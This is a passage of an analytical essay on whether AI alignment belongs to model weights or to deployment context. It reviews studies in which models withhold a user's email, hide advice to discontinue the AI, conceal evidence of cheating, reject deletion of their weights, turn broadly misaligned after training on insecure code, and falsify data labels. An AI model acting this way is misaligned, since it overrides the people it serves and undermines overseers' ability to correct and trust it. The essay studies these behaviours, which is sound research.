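| Rate without the feature | Odds | Odds × 1.5 | Rate with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0101 | 0.0152 | 1.5% |
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.167 | 14.3% |
| 50% | 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 90% | 9 | 13.5 | 93.1% |

An odds ratio of 1.5 increases the rate of a rare behaviour by about half, but it raises a rate of 90% only to about 93%. Two features with this odds ratio would together multiply the odds by 2.25, raising a rate of 10% to 20%. The equation assumes that features don't strengthen or weaken each other's effects. Järviniemi and colleagues tested for a few such interactions and found no significant ones, but their search wasn't thorough.

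Four features had the largest effects: stating a goal, a conflict over that goal, telling the model not to take actions that people would disapprove of, and telling it to act independently or consult someone. According to UK AISI's summary of the study, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a stated goal and a conflict over it each changed the rate of unsanctioned behaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5. When either had a significant effect on a given model in a given environment, it increased that rate 92% of the time. The strategic features as a group explained slightly over half of what all 12 features could explain, and this share didn't clearly rise or fall in more capable models.

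The results for stated goals are some evidence that a system prompt can be a circumstance of possession for a goal. When the company gives the model an aim, the model becomes more likely to act on it, even if a person in the company wants something else. But an agent pursuing an outcome should also care whether its action will work. It has little reason to suppress a message, for example, if the reader will hear the same news in a meeting that afternoon. Järviniemi and colleagues also varied whether the action would work, and found only small effects on the models' behavior. They take this as some evidence that the models were responding more to whatever stood out in the story than to the consequences of their actions.

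They caution that the models may not have understood whether their actions would work, and that the clues were often only a line or two long, whereas a conflict over goals could take up several paragraphs. A shopping assistant might similarly miss a one-line notice that the payment system is down, even if it were strongly disposed to make the sale.

The effects of the two kinds of instruction are harder to interpret. An instruction not to do anything the user would dislike might mask a tendency or remove it, and the study recorded only how often the behaviour occurred, which isn't enough to distinguish the two. One version of the instruction to act independently ended with "You Can Just Do Things," so an increase in unsanctioned behaviour under it could mean that the assistant was doing as it was told.

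### Whose instructions Marcus's assistant followed

The chip purchase shows how much can depend on a single environment. In some runs, the system prompt told the assistant to support decisions that maximise business value. The chips that Marcus opposed would save the company $8–10 million and secure a partnership worth about $50 million. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often held back his email and asked him to confirm it. This counted as unsanctioned because the decision was urgent and he was busy. In one unusually long piece of reasoning, the model tried to work out whether Marcus's request or the company's stated mission took priority.

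When there was no conflict over goals, the Claude 4.5 models almost never failed to send the email. A conscientious human assistant might also have checked with Marcus before sending an email that could cost the company millions, so the failures under conflict aren't clear evidence that the models resist users whose values differ from theirs. Järviniemi and colleagues report finding nothing obviously misaligned in the reasoning. When they left out this environment and three others where the behaviour could have innocent explanations, the effects of stated goals and conflicts became much smaller in the more capable half of the models. The average factor of 1.5 is therefore not a reliable guide to how today's strongest models respond to a conflict in general.

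The case also illustrates how a prompt can add a goal without removing the one it competes with. The context window contained both the company's mission and Marcus's request, and the assistant had some reason to follow each. It may have had a goal of obeying and needed to decide whom to obey, or it may have adopted the company's goal as its own, in which case Marcus was an obstacle. Asking him to confirm fits either explanation, whereas quietly deleting his draft would have fitted the second better.

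### Scenarios tuned until something goes wrong

Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their tests. They had to rewrite the environments until some appeared, and they believe other researchers commonly do the same. Rewriting environments this way is reasonable for showing that a failure is possible, but it can mislead anyone who then tries to explain the failure by changing one feature of the environment.

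Suppose a researcher suspects that models misbehave when someone threatens to replace them. She writes 20 versions of a scenario containing such a threat and runs each one 50 times. If the true rate of misbehavior is 2% in every version, she should expect an average of one case per version, but the highest count may well be three by chance, a rate of 6%. She picks that version, removes the threat and runs it again. The rate falls to about 2%, and she concludes that the threat was responsible. But the rate would probably have fallen even if she had left the threat in.

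More data would fix that mistake, but not a related one. If someone files a key by trial and error until it opens a particular lock, almost any further change to the key will stop it from working, so a failure after one change doesn't show that the changed part was especially important. A scenario that a researcher has repeatedly adjusted to produce misconduct may be like that key. Removing the threat from the scenario stops the misconduct, but changing the company's name might stop it too.

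Järviniemi and colleagues reduced the problem by testing each rewrite on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models, to avoid fitting the scenario to one combination. They still gave some combinations more weight, including a stated goal in 89% of samples and a conflict in 75%, partly to produce more cases to study. They think this does little harm to comparisons between features, but accept that the environments remain artificial and the results may not carry over to ordinary use.

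A prompt found by this kind of search might trigger a tendency that would also appear in other situations, but it might instead confuse the model or lead it to play a part in an obviously dramatic story. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, a post by a member of the UK AISI team, distinguishes showing that a model sometimes misbehaves badly from showing why. A model that resists being shut down might be protecting its own goals, or it might think that a shutdown would be bad for the people who run it. One dramatic case is enough to show that training has failed to prevent the behaviour, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

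### One model in several jobs

Järviniemi and colleagues also reported how often each model misbehaved in each environment. The environments differ in their prompts, tools and materials, so these figures show how much the behaviour of one set of weights can vary when most of its context changes at once.

| Job and unsanctioned behaviour | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
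| Drafting emails: not sending Marcus's objection | 53% | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| Sorting messages: hiding advice to discontinue the AI | 6% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Handling security alerts: not reporting that an AI may have copied itself out | 1% | 0% | 1% | 8% |
| Reviewing security decisions: not pointing out a wrong automated decision | 3% | 30% | 92% | 17% |
| Checking test records: recommending release although an AI cheated | 1% | 0% | 89% | 63% |

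The ranking of these models from best to worst behaved depends on the environment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the highest rate in the first row and one of the lowest in the last. GPT-5 never misbehaved in ten of the 11 environments but did so 30% of the time in the other. An auditor who tested GPT-5 in only one environment could therefore have found either no misbehavior or a 30% rate.

But the large numbers in the last two rows may reflect the models' abilities more than their goals. Many models didn't read all the test records before recommending release, and a model can't conceal evidence in a file it hasn't opened. Llama 3.3 70B made the wrong recommendation in 7,107 of 7,118 attempts. Some models also seem to have misunderstood the task of reviewing security decisions. A better tool for opening files might lower these rates without making any model more honest, just as a better search tool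 might help a shopping assistant find cheaper machines without making it less inclined to sell.

Marcus's email is different, because these models could easily send an email, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained why it was hesitating. To separate the two causes in the other jobs, an experimenter could first check whether a model finds the cheating when simply asked to look for it. If it finds the cheating then, but recommends release when it has a reason to want release, its aim is more likely to be what changed.

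Greater ability can also make a model's choices depend more on context. In Trhlik and colleagues' country experiment, the smallest model changed its choices least between writing tasks and the most capable model changed them most. A model that lacks the skill to tell what suits a school essay will look steadier, so consistent results across contexts are not always a sign of firm values.

The scaffold also determines how much a model can write before it acts, and Trhlik and colleagues tested the effect of this by removing the reasoning step. Llama 3.3 70B normally had up to 768 tokens to reason about the two countries. When they told it to answer at once, its choices became more consistent within each writing task, with 88% staying the same when they swapped the order of the options, up from 82%. Differences between the tasks then became easier to detect. So the Reddit post task affected the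 model's choices even when the model didn't first write out reasoning that led to a Redditor's opinion. A line naming the task was enough, which fits either a trigger or a circumstance of possession, and leaves open whether the preference belonged to the model or to the post's author.

### Whether the model knows that it is a test

A test is itself a context, and some models can recognise it. In the office experiments, Claude Opus 4.5 voiced at least a suspicion that it was being tested in 30% of the transcripts that Järviniemi and colleagues checked. Suspicion could make a model more careful, so that it misbehaves less in an artificial office than in a realistic one. It could also make a model misbehave more, if the model plays along with a plot that it would never take seriously at work. Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell from their data whether suspicion changed how often models misbehaved.

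Small cues in a prompt may affect behaviour. The most capable group of models behaved slightly differently when the prompt told them to put their reasoning inside a tag called "SCRATCHPAD_REASONING", which earlier alignment tests had often used. A tag's name gives a model no new aim or ability, so if it affects behaviour at all, it probably does so by triggering something the weights have learned about tests.

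Evaluators can make a test harder for a model to recognise. When UK AISI examined whether three Claude models would sabotage safety research, it built a scaffold that simulates a realistic deployment. This makes the results more relevant to real use, but they are still evidence mainly about deployments like the one simulated.

*Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs* proposes a stricter standard, judging an account of a model's motives by how well it predicts behaviour in environments that nobody used to develop the account. This would also test whether a model has one disposition worth describing. If researchers could observe GPT-5 in ten of the office jobs and correctly predict its 30% failure rate in the eleventh, they would know something about the weights that carries over from one context to another. If they had to watch the eleventh job before they could predict that rate,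 they would know only about the deployments they had observed, and would have to study the next one separately.

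## Experiments that keep the context and change the weights

Researchers can also train copies of one model differently and then give every copy the same prompt. If the copies respond differently, the cause must be their weights or random sampling.

### Teaching a model what "I" refers to

In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Yijie Hao and Joyce Ho trained five copies of each of five open-weight models to give different accounts of what they are. They trained one copy to describe itself as its weights, another as a single running process, a third as a model family, a fourth as an objective and a fifth as a set of preferences.

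Each copy trained on 1,200 short questions and answers about what "I" refers to, what else would count as the same individual, and what would end it. For example, one copy learned that it ends when its exact set of weights no longer exists anywhere. Hao and Ho left out any answer that stated or implied a preference, an intention or a value judgement, and had another model check every pair. So the copy in this example had learned that deleting its weights would end it, but not that this would be bad.

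They then told each model that it was running in a production service and that an operator wanted its approval for a change. In one case, the operator proposed to replace the model's weights and delete every copy of the old ones. Both sets of weights met the team's requirements, so the model had no practical reason to object. For each proposal, the table shows the average of the rejection rates that Hao and Ho list for the five models, excluding undecided replies.

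| What the proposal would end | Untrained models | Copies that identify with it | Copies that identify with something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parameters | 53% | 71% | 24% |
| The running process | 29% | 62% | 7% |
| The model series | 39% | 82% | 58% |
| The objective | 69% | 69% | 62% |
| The preferences | 97% | 91% | 67% |

In their main text, Hao and Ho report increases of 45, 52, 27, 8 and 24 percentage points over the untrained models, but their model-by-model rates give changes of 18, 32, 43, 0 and −6 points. The published increases roughly match a comparison with the other trained copies. This comparison is a useful control because all the copies had the same kind and amount of training and differed only in what they learned to identify with. It shows that the training affected which changes a model resisted, but not that it always made the model more resistant than it was before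 training.

The last two rows are less surprising because untrained models already rejected nearly every change to their preferences, so the rate could hardly rise, and because one of the five models, gpt-oss-120b, reached a decision about its objective in only 9 of 64 attempts before training. Without that model, the rate for objectives rises from 64% to 79%. Gemma is a large exception to the averages. It rejected ending its running process every time before training, but only 22% of the time after learning that it was that process.

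Another scenario tested whether the models' approval depended on what would replace them or only on being deleted. The operator proposed shutting a model down, deleting its parameters and giving its work to a replacement. Copies that identified with their weights approved 74% of the time if the replacement was an exact duplicate, but only 18% if it was an unrelated model. The untrained models approved 47% of the time for a duplicate and 58% for an unrelated model. Copies that identified with the running process mostly refused in both cases, as expected, since the process would end either way.

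The copies that identified with their weights accepted the deletion of one set of parameters when the same parameters would survive elsewhere, which is some of the flexibility we expect of a goal. Untrained models configured a successor to follow the operator 96% of the time. The trained copies that identified with their objective did so 46% of the time, and about as often trained the successor to see itself as their continuation.

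But all of these tests were single questions with a fixed set of options, and no model had tools or had to find a way round an obstacle. A model could reject the deletion of its weights because a character who says "I am my weights" would probably do so, much as a model writing a Reddit post might choose a country its readers like. Hao and Ho also trained each copy only once, so we don't know how much the results would vary between training runs. The experiment is good evidence that weights can carry a preference into situations the training never mentioned, but weaker evidence that they carry a goal.

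### One bad habit, many bad answers

Training can also give a model a trait that nobody intended to teach. Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026; result first announced in 2025). When they then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The rate for GPT-4.1 after the same training was about 50%.

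Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when they trained models on secure code, so further training on code was not enough to cause it. It also seemed not to appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. They suggest that the intent the model perceives behind the code matters, as well as the code itself.

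Other researchers have produced the effect by training models from several companies on bad medical advice, risky financial tips and recommendations for extreme sports. The training text doesn't have to look harmful. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that training a model on lists of numbers written by a misaligned model could make the new model misaligned, even after numbers with bad associations, such as 666, were removed. The lists contained no statement of a bad aim, unlike the memory files in Smallville, where anyone could read that a resident wanted to hold a party.

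But it isn't clear that any of these models has a bad goal. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed". A model that praises Nazis in one reply and gives dangerous medical advice in the next need not be trying to achieve anything, and the trait seems more like a person's short temper than a plan.

### Directions that track a trait

Some researchers have looked for the trait inside the network. At a given layer, the activations for one token form a list of thousands of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find a direction for malice, a researcher can record these points while a model is being malicious and while it isn't, and subtract one average from the other:

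v = (average of h with the trait) − (average of h without it)

where h is the list of activations. The result, v, is a persona vector. The further a new h lies along v, the more strongly the trait seems to be active. A researcher can also change the activations directly, replacing h with h + αv. A positive α should strengthen the trait and a negative one should weaken it. This is called steering.

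According to Betley and colleagues, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that adding or subtracting such vectors, either during training or while the model was answering, changed the level of emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues (2025) found that training on insecure code strengthened a "toxic persona" feature, which was then active on prompts unrelated to code. Beckmann and Butlin think that directions like these explain why one bad habit spreads to other behaviour. In their view, the network already has a way to represent a whole character, and the training pushes it towards that character.

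Steering changes the model's behaviour while the weights and the text stay the same, so it is good evidence that activations along the steered direction help to cause the behaviour. But steering doesn't show whether the weights or the prompt normally produce those activations. Training on insecure code can push a model's activations towards malice, and a system prompt that tells a copy without that training to be evil might do the same. A model that becomes nastier under steering also hasn't necessarily acquired an outcome to pursue.

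### Requesting a behaviour to prevent it

Training and prompts interact in a more surprising way in inoculation prompting, a technique that reduces an unwanted behaviour by asking for it during training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrated it with answers that were both in Spanish and in capital letters. Suppose we want a model to learn the capitals but not the Spanish. In their version with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, the procedure was:

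1. Take about 2,000 maths questions with answers in capitalised Spanish.
2. Before each question, add the system prompt "You always respond in Spanish."
3. Train the model on these examples in the usual way.
4. Remove the instruction and ask the model other questions.

A model was trained on Spanish replies written in capitals, with prompts that asked for Spanish. Given a neutral prompt that asked for concise answers, it then replied in capitalised English 75% of the time, although it had seen no such replies in training. When the training prompts asked for capitals instead, the model replied in ordinary Spanish 96% of the time. A model trained without either instruction learned both to reply in Spanish and to use capitals.

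Tan and colleagues suggest that an instruction works by making the behaviour less surprising. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty, which for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 1% without the instruction and 90% with it, the instruction lowers the penalty from about 4.6 to 0.1. So when the prompt already asks for Spanish, there is little penalty left for training to reduce by making the weights favour Spanish in general. Training still has to teach the model to use capitals, which the prompt didn't mention.

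They also used the method on emergent misalignment. When every training example began with "You are a malicious, evil assistant", models still learned to write insecure code but rarely gave harmful answers to other questions. A prompt telling the model that its code often contained subtle errors had the same effect, but a very similar prompt with no mention of errors did not.

Whether an instruction works can depend on the model's weights. Tan and colleagues first taught a model to speak German when told "You are Alice" and Spanish when told "You are Bob." They then trained it on German answers with "You are Alice" as the inoculation, and it still spoke Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, the inoculation failed and the model spoke German as Bob. The inoculation worked only if the model's weights already connected Alice with German.

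*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper with the same main title, tested the method on cheating in coding tasks, flattery, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. In four of five comparisons, instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training also tended to prevent it better afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. The exception was a model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions. None of the instructions made it cheat, so this measure couldn't distinguish between them. Tiny differences in wording can also change how well the method works. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

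### When the behaviour comes back

A model that behaves well without the instruction may still have learned to behave badly when it sees a similar one. Tan and colleagues found that inoculated models often gave harmful answers again under prompts such as "You are evil." More strangely, the prompt "You write secure code" had some of the same effect.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this systematically in *Conditional misalignment*. They inoculated GPT-4.1 against insecure code and found that innocuous prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" could make it misaligned. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on a copy trained on secure code, so the prompts alone were not responsible.

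In one of their experiments, inoculation even made a behaviour more frequent in some contexts. They trained GPT-4.1 on a mix of ordinary answers and answers that fitted Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, it said its name was Hitler in 31% of trials that used the same answer format as the training. With the inoculation "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", nine of ten trained models rarely or never said so when that instruction was absent, but did almost every time when it was present. These nine also said so at substantial rates when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The models seem to have learned to respond to something about the instruction's wording, not just its meaning.

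*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found a similar pattern with an invented token. Prompts containing the token made the trained model more misaligned, and prompts negating the original instruction often did too. The effect depended on the training, not just the prompts.

In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to predict which prompts will have this effect. They trained models on five kinds of bad advice, with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt as the inoculation. The smaller model they tested gave harmful answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt. Some of that increase could be obedience, since the model was prompted to be malicious, so they tried many other prompts and recorded the model's activations just before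 it replied. The closer those activations were to the model's average activations during training, the more often it misbehaved, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Similarity between the texts of the prompts predicted misbehavior less well, with a correlation of 0.67.

For the habit of writing in capitals, the difference was much larger (0.90 against −0.24). Kwon and colleagues caution that these are only correlations. But the results fit the idea that a prompt brings back the behaviour when it puts the network in a state like the one it was in during training, even if the prompts look nothing alike to a person.

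Inoculation is still useful. With the inoculation prompt restored, Dubiński and colleagues found a misalignment rate of 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had trained on its own answers, compared with 21.6% when it had trained on another model's. They also report that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in more realistic training, though those tests left out the training instruction. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests whether the remaining problem can be fixed by training the model to answer the same way with or without the inoculation prompt.

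Ordinary safety training can leave a similar gap. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave chat-format safety training to models that had learned to cheat. The misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the models acted as agents, so a developer who tested only conversations would have thought the training had worked.

As with the shopping assistants, we could say either that certain prompts trigger a disposition of the weights or that a copy has the disposition only under those prompts. The first description is a better warning to anyone about to use the weights in a new product.

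### Why the weights may have no single share

These experiments show that weights make a difference in a given context, but not that weights are enough for a goal. In Barack and Jaegle's circuit, replacing a flat battery makes the bulb light, but the battery could not have lit it without the wire and the socket. Even the models that Betley and colleagues tested without a system prompt had a question to answer and software to run them. The same applies to prompts. Changing a Smallville resident's file can change the resident's goal, but the file can't pursue a goal by itself.

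It is sometimes clear how much of a behaviour comes from the weights and how much from the context. Suppose an assistant oversells in 10% of conversations. New weights alone raise this to 20%, a new prompt alone raises it to 40%, and both together raise it to 50%. The new weights add 10 points with either prompt, and the new prompt adds 30 points with either set of weights, so the weights account for a quarter of the 40-point increase.

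Dubiński and colleagues got different results. They trained GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation, then asked it general questions with and without a system prompt that made it format its answers as code.

| | No system prompt | Coding system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 0% misaligned | 0% misaligned |
| GPT-4o after training | Under 0.4% misaligned | 22.3% misaligned |

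Suppose we start at the top left of the table and change the weights first. The rate rises by at most 0.4 points, and adding the prompt then raises it by about 22 more, so the prompt seems to account for nearly all of the increase. If we add the prompt first, the rate doesn't change, and changing the weights then raises it by 22.3 points, so the weights seem to account for all of it. The table gives us no basis for choosing between the two orders. The effect of each change depends on whether the other has been made, which statisticians call an interaction.

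Averaging the two orders would give the weights about half the credit. But this rule splits the credit evenly whenever neither change has any effect without the other, as with a key and its lock, so the even split gives no information about either one.

Whether the two changes interact can depend on how we measure their effects. Suppose the rate is 1% with neither change, 10% with only the new weights or only the prompt, and 55% with both. In percentage points, the changes interact, because the new weights add 9 points without the prompt and 45 with it. Järviniemi and colleagues used odds for their office experiments. In odds, the changes in this example don't interact, because each multiplies the odds by 11 whether or not the other has been made.

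The zeros in the table for GPT-4o could hide something similar. For the trained model, the coding prompt multiplied the odds of a misaligned answer by about 70, assuming a rate of 0.4% without it. If the original model's true rate was 0.001%, the same multiplication would raise it to only about 0.07%, and a sample of 800 answers could easily contain no misaligned ones. We could then divide the effect between weights and prompt on an odds scale, but the split would depend on a rate too small for the experiment to measure.

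Questions about a particular change are easier to answer. A company that needs the coding prompt would gain about 22 points by going back to the original weights, and one that has to keep the trained weights would gain nearly the same amount by dropping the prompt. Going back to the original weights is safer, however, because it removes the effects of the insecure code under every prompt, while dropping one prompt helps only until a user or a tool supplies another that has the same effect.

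## What a claim that a model is aligned is about

An alignment claim is a statement that an AI model or system pursues, or will pursue, what it is meant to pursue. Suppose the developer of the model behind the two shopping assistants announces that the model is aligned. The retailer may take this as a promise about its own assistant, and a regulator may take it as a promise about every use the licence allows. The developer may have meant only that failures are rare on average. One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, after training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers without a system prompt but many with a coding prompt.

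### Four things the claim can mean

Let d be a deployment, including its system prompt, scaffold, tools, users and task. Let r(d) be the model's failure rate in d, where failing means acting against what it is meant to pursue, and let ε be the highest failure rate we would accept.

| What the claim is about | The claim | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| One deployment, d₀ | r(d₀) ≤ ε | Tests of that deployment, or monitoring while people use it |
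| The average over a stated mix, where w(d) is the share of use in deployment d | Σ w(d) r(d) ≤ ε | The failure rate and share of each deployment, or a random sample of all use |
| Every deployment in a stated class D | r(d) ≤ ε for every d in D | A test of each deployment if D is short; otherwise a determined search for failures, and a reason to think it would have found them |
| The weights' whole pattern of response | For every d, the model pursues the goal g(d), and g(d) is acceptable | Correct predictions of the model's goals in new deployments, and evidence about what produces them |

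The third claim implies the first for any deployment in D, and the second for any mix of deployments from D. The second claim is much weaker, because even if the average is at most ε, a deployment with a share w of all use could have a failure rate as high as ε/w. For example, an average of 0.2% allows a rate of 20% in a deployment that accounts for 1% of use.

The fourth claim has two parts because an accurate description of the weights may not be reassuring. If a model pursues whatever goal the system prompt states, for example, a dishonest deployer could give it a dishonest goal. We also need to know who decides what is acceptable. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system prompts, lists the developer, deployer, user and policymaker among those whose interests count. An assistant that sells the woman a £900 washing machine might be aligned with the retailer but not with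 her.

The first three claims are about behaviour, which is easier to measure than goals. A model may fail through incompetence even if its goal is good, or have a low failure rate because it lacks the skill or opportunity to pursue a bad goal. A low failure rate is therefore good evidence about goals only if the tests gave the model a real chance to misbehave.

Even for one deployment, a strict claim takes a lot of testing. If a model never fails in n independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, so a limit of 0.01% requires about 30,000 tests without a failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a result on a similar scale from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified no data labels in 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. This suggests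 a rate below 0.015% when the prompt includes that explanation. Without it, Astra falsified labels 17 times in 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. Apollo also warned that low rates in its tests are weak evidence about alignment, partly because Astra often remarked that it was being tested.

No number of successful tests can establish that a model is acceptable in every deployment of an open-ended class. If 300 deployments drawn at random from the class are all acceptable, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the class is bad. In a class of a million deployments, that could still leave thousands of bad ones, and a single one refutes the claim. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud when they acted as agents in experiments. Such cases count heavily against a claim about every deployment, but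 they hardly affect a claim about the average, because nobody knows how often similar situations arise in ordinary use.

### The same weights with a different mix of uses

Suppose the developer's customers use one model for three jobs. It rarely fails when answering questions about products, fails slightly more often when handling refunds, and much more often when reordering stock overnight with nobody watching.

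| Job | Failure rate | Share of use this year | Share of use next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 0.01% | 70% | 40% |
| Handling refunds | 0.1% | 25% | 20% |
| Reordering stock | 4% | 5% | 40% |
| **Average failure rate** | | **0.232%** | **1.624%** |

This year's average is 0.70 × 0.01% + 0.25 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 4%, which is 0.232%. Next year's is 0.40 × 0.01% + 0.20 × 0.1% + 0.40 × 4%, which is 1.624%. The average becomes seven times as high, although the weights haven't changed and the model is no worse at any of the jobs. In a million tasks, there would be 16,240 failures instead of 2,320. The highest of the three failure rates stays at 4%, so a shop that uses the model only to reorder stock has no reason to care about either average.

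Whether the average is intrinsic to the weights depends on how the developer words the claim, as it did with the shape of the contents of Maria's pocket. "Fails less than 0.3% of the time in a mix of 70% questions, 25% refunds and 5% reordering" is true of the weights and every duplicate of them, whatever customers do next year. "Fails less than 0.3% of the time in use" can become false if customers change what they use the model for. Both claims are legitimate, but a developer who publishes the second has to keep checking that it is still true.

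The mix also affects what an auditor will find. If she examines 1,000 tasks drawn at random from this year's use, she should expect about two failures and has a 10% chance of seeing none. If she instead runs 100 tests of overnight reordering, she should expect four failures and has less than a 2% chance of seeing none. Testing in proportion to use therefore works well for estimating the average failure rate but is inefficient for finding the job with the highest one.

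### Whether safety is a property of models

A similar dispute about safety began in March 2024, when Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that most questions about AI safety have no answer until someone specifies a context. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The page behind the link makes it malicious, and the criminal doesn't need to show that page to the model, so a model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

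The argument can be set out like this:

1. Whether a request is harmful often depends on facts outside the request.
2. A person who wants to misuse a model can withhold those facts.
3. The model then can't distinguish the harmful request from a harmless one.
4. So it must either help with both or refuse both.
5. Therefore, no change to the model alone can prevent the misuse without also blocking legitimate use.

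Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of blocked websites. They also argue that any model can be misused, so testers should stop asking whether one can be and instead give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

They limit the argument mainly to misuse, and think it applies less strongly to accidents, bias and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by means its developers didn't intend. Within misuse, they make exceptions for outputs that are wrong whatever anyone does with them, such as sexual images of children or memorised copyrighted material. They originally listed non-consensual intimate images as an exception, but withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person in the image consented.

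Cullen O'Keefe's reply that May, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), agreed with some of this but rejected the blanket conclusion. O'Keefe argued that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its context, and that choosing between them takes skill. Where to intervene is a separate question from whether safety is a property of the model or the system. A landlord can make a flat safer by changing the lock or by getting the old key back, and we can't infer from either choice whether the danger was a property of the key. But O'Keefe's question is more useful to a company deciding what to do about a risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor's own exceptions support his answer.

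### From misuse to goals

The argument about misuse doesn't directly apply to goals. In the phishing example, the bad aim belongs to the criminal, and the model fails to prevent the harm because it doesn't know about the harmful link. Telling the model would solve the problem if it were disposed to refuse. If the model itself had a goal of deceiving people, more information might only help it deceive them. So the phishing example shows that an aligned model can be unsafe, but it doesn't show that alignment depends on context.

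A misaligned model can also be safe in a particular deployment. For example, if a model tends to push warranties, a scaffold can delete every mention of them. But a second company that licensed the model without the scaffold would still need to know about this tendency.

Part of the argument does apply to goals, because the facts that make an action misaligned may also lie outside the conversation. An assistant that deletes a customer's records may be carrying out a lawful request or destroying evidence. If nobody tells it which, even a model with excellent goals could do the wrong thing. An auditor would be wrong to count this against the model's goals, because the error would come from missing information.

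The stronger reason to think that alignment depends on context is that a prompt can change what a model pursues, as it did in the experiments on context. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that safety guarantees obtained under one framing give limited assurance under another. This reason is independent of Narayanan and Kapoor's, since it would apply even if nobody tried to misuse a model.

Since 2024, leading developers have moved many of their defences against misuse outside the weights, much as Narayanan and Kapoor recommended, though they also still train models to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic, for example, offers one set of weights under two names. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. For misaligned behaviour,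 however, OpenAI calls the model's underlying alignment the "main lever" and treats monitoring as an extra layer of protection. This division makes sense if misuse usually begins with a user and misalignment usually begins in training, but it fits less well when a deployer's prompt supplies the goal.

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that evidence about a model alone cannot show whether it is aligned in deployment. The paper writes deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the weights, S the scaffolding (including the prompt) and C the wider deployment context. In its example, two hospitals use the same weights to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model, while the other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and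 allergies first. No test of M alone could reveal which hospital's system will ask about allergies. The paper proposes that anyone making an alignment claim should state whether the evidence comes from the model, its responses to fixed inputs, its interactions with users, or an actual deployment.

They are right that tests of the weights can't identify what a particular deployment will do, but such tests can still support a general claim. If a model had never recommended a dangerous combination of drugs under several hundred varied scaffolds, a third hospital would have some reason to expect the same under its own scaffold, and more reason the more closely that scaffold resembled the ones tested. In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three leading models a prompt designed to help users check the answers. The prompt raised one model's score for helping users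 do this to the maximum and had no measurable effect on another's, so a scaffold that works with one set of weights may not work with another.

### Upstream and downstream safety

Engineers in older industries have long had to decide when they can assess a component separately from its use. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call work on a general model "upstream" and the assessment of a product in its setting "downstream". Downstream, engineers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. The same humanoid robot needs separate safety cases for a care home, where it must limit its force around frail residents, and a factory, where the main risk may be to maintenance staff, who must be able to switch it off.

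The car industry allows engineers to analyse a component "out of context", before they know which vehicle it will go into. McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult, because analysing every possible design is harder than analysing one actual design. For example, an electric motor could drive a single wheel, the rear axle alone, or the rear axle together with two more motors at the front. The makers of a language model face a much larger version of the problem, because their customers can write any prompt and connect almost any tool.

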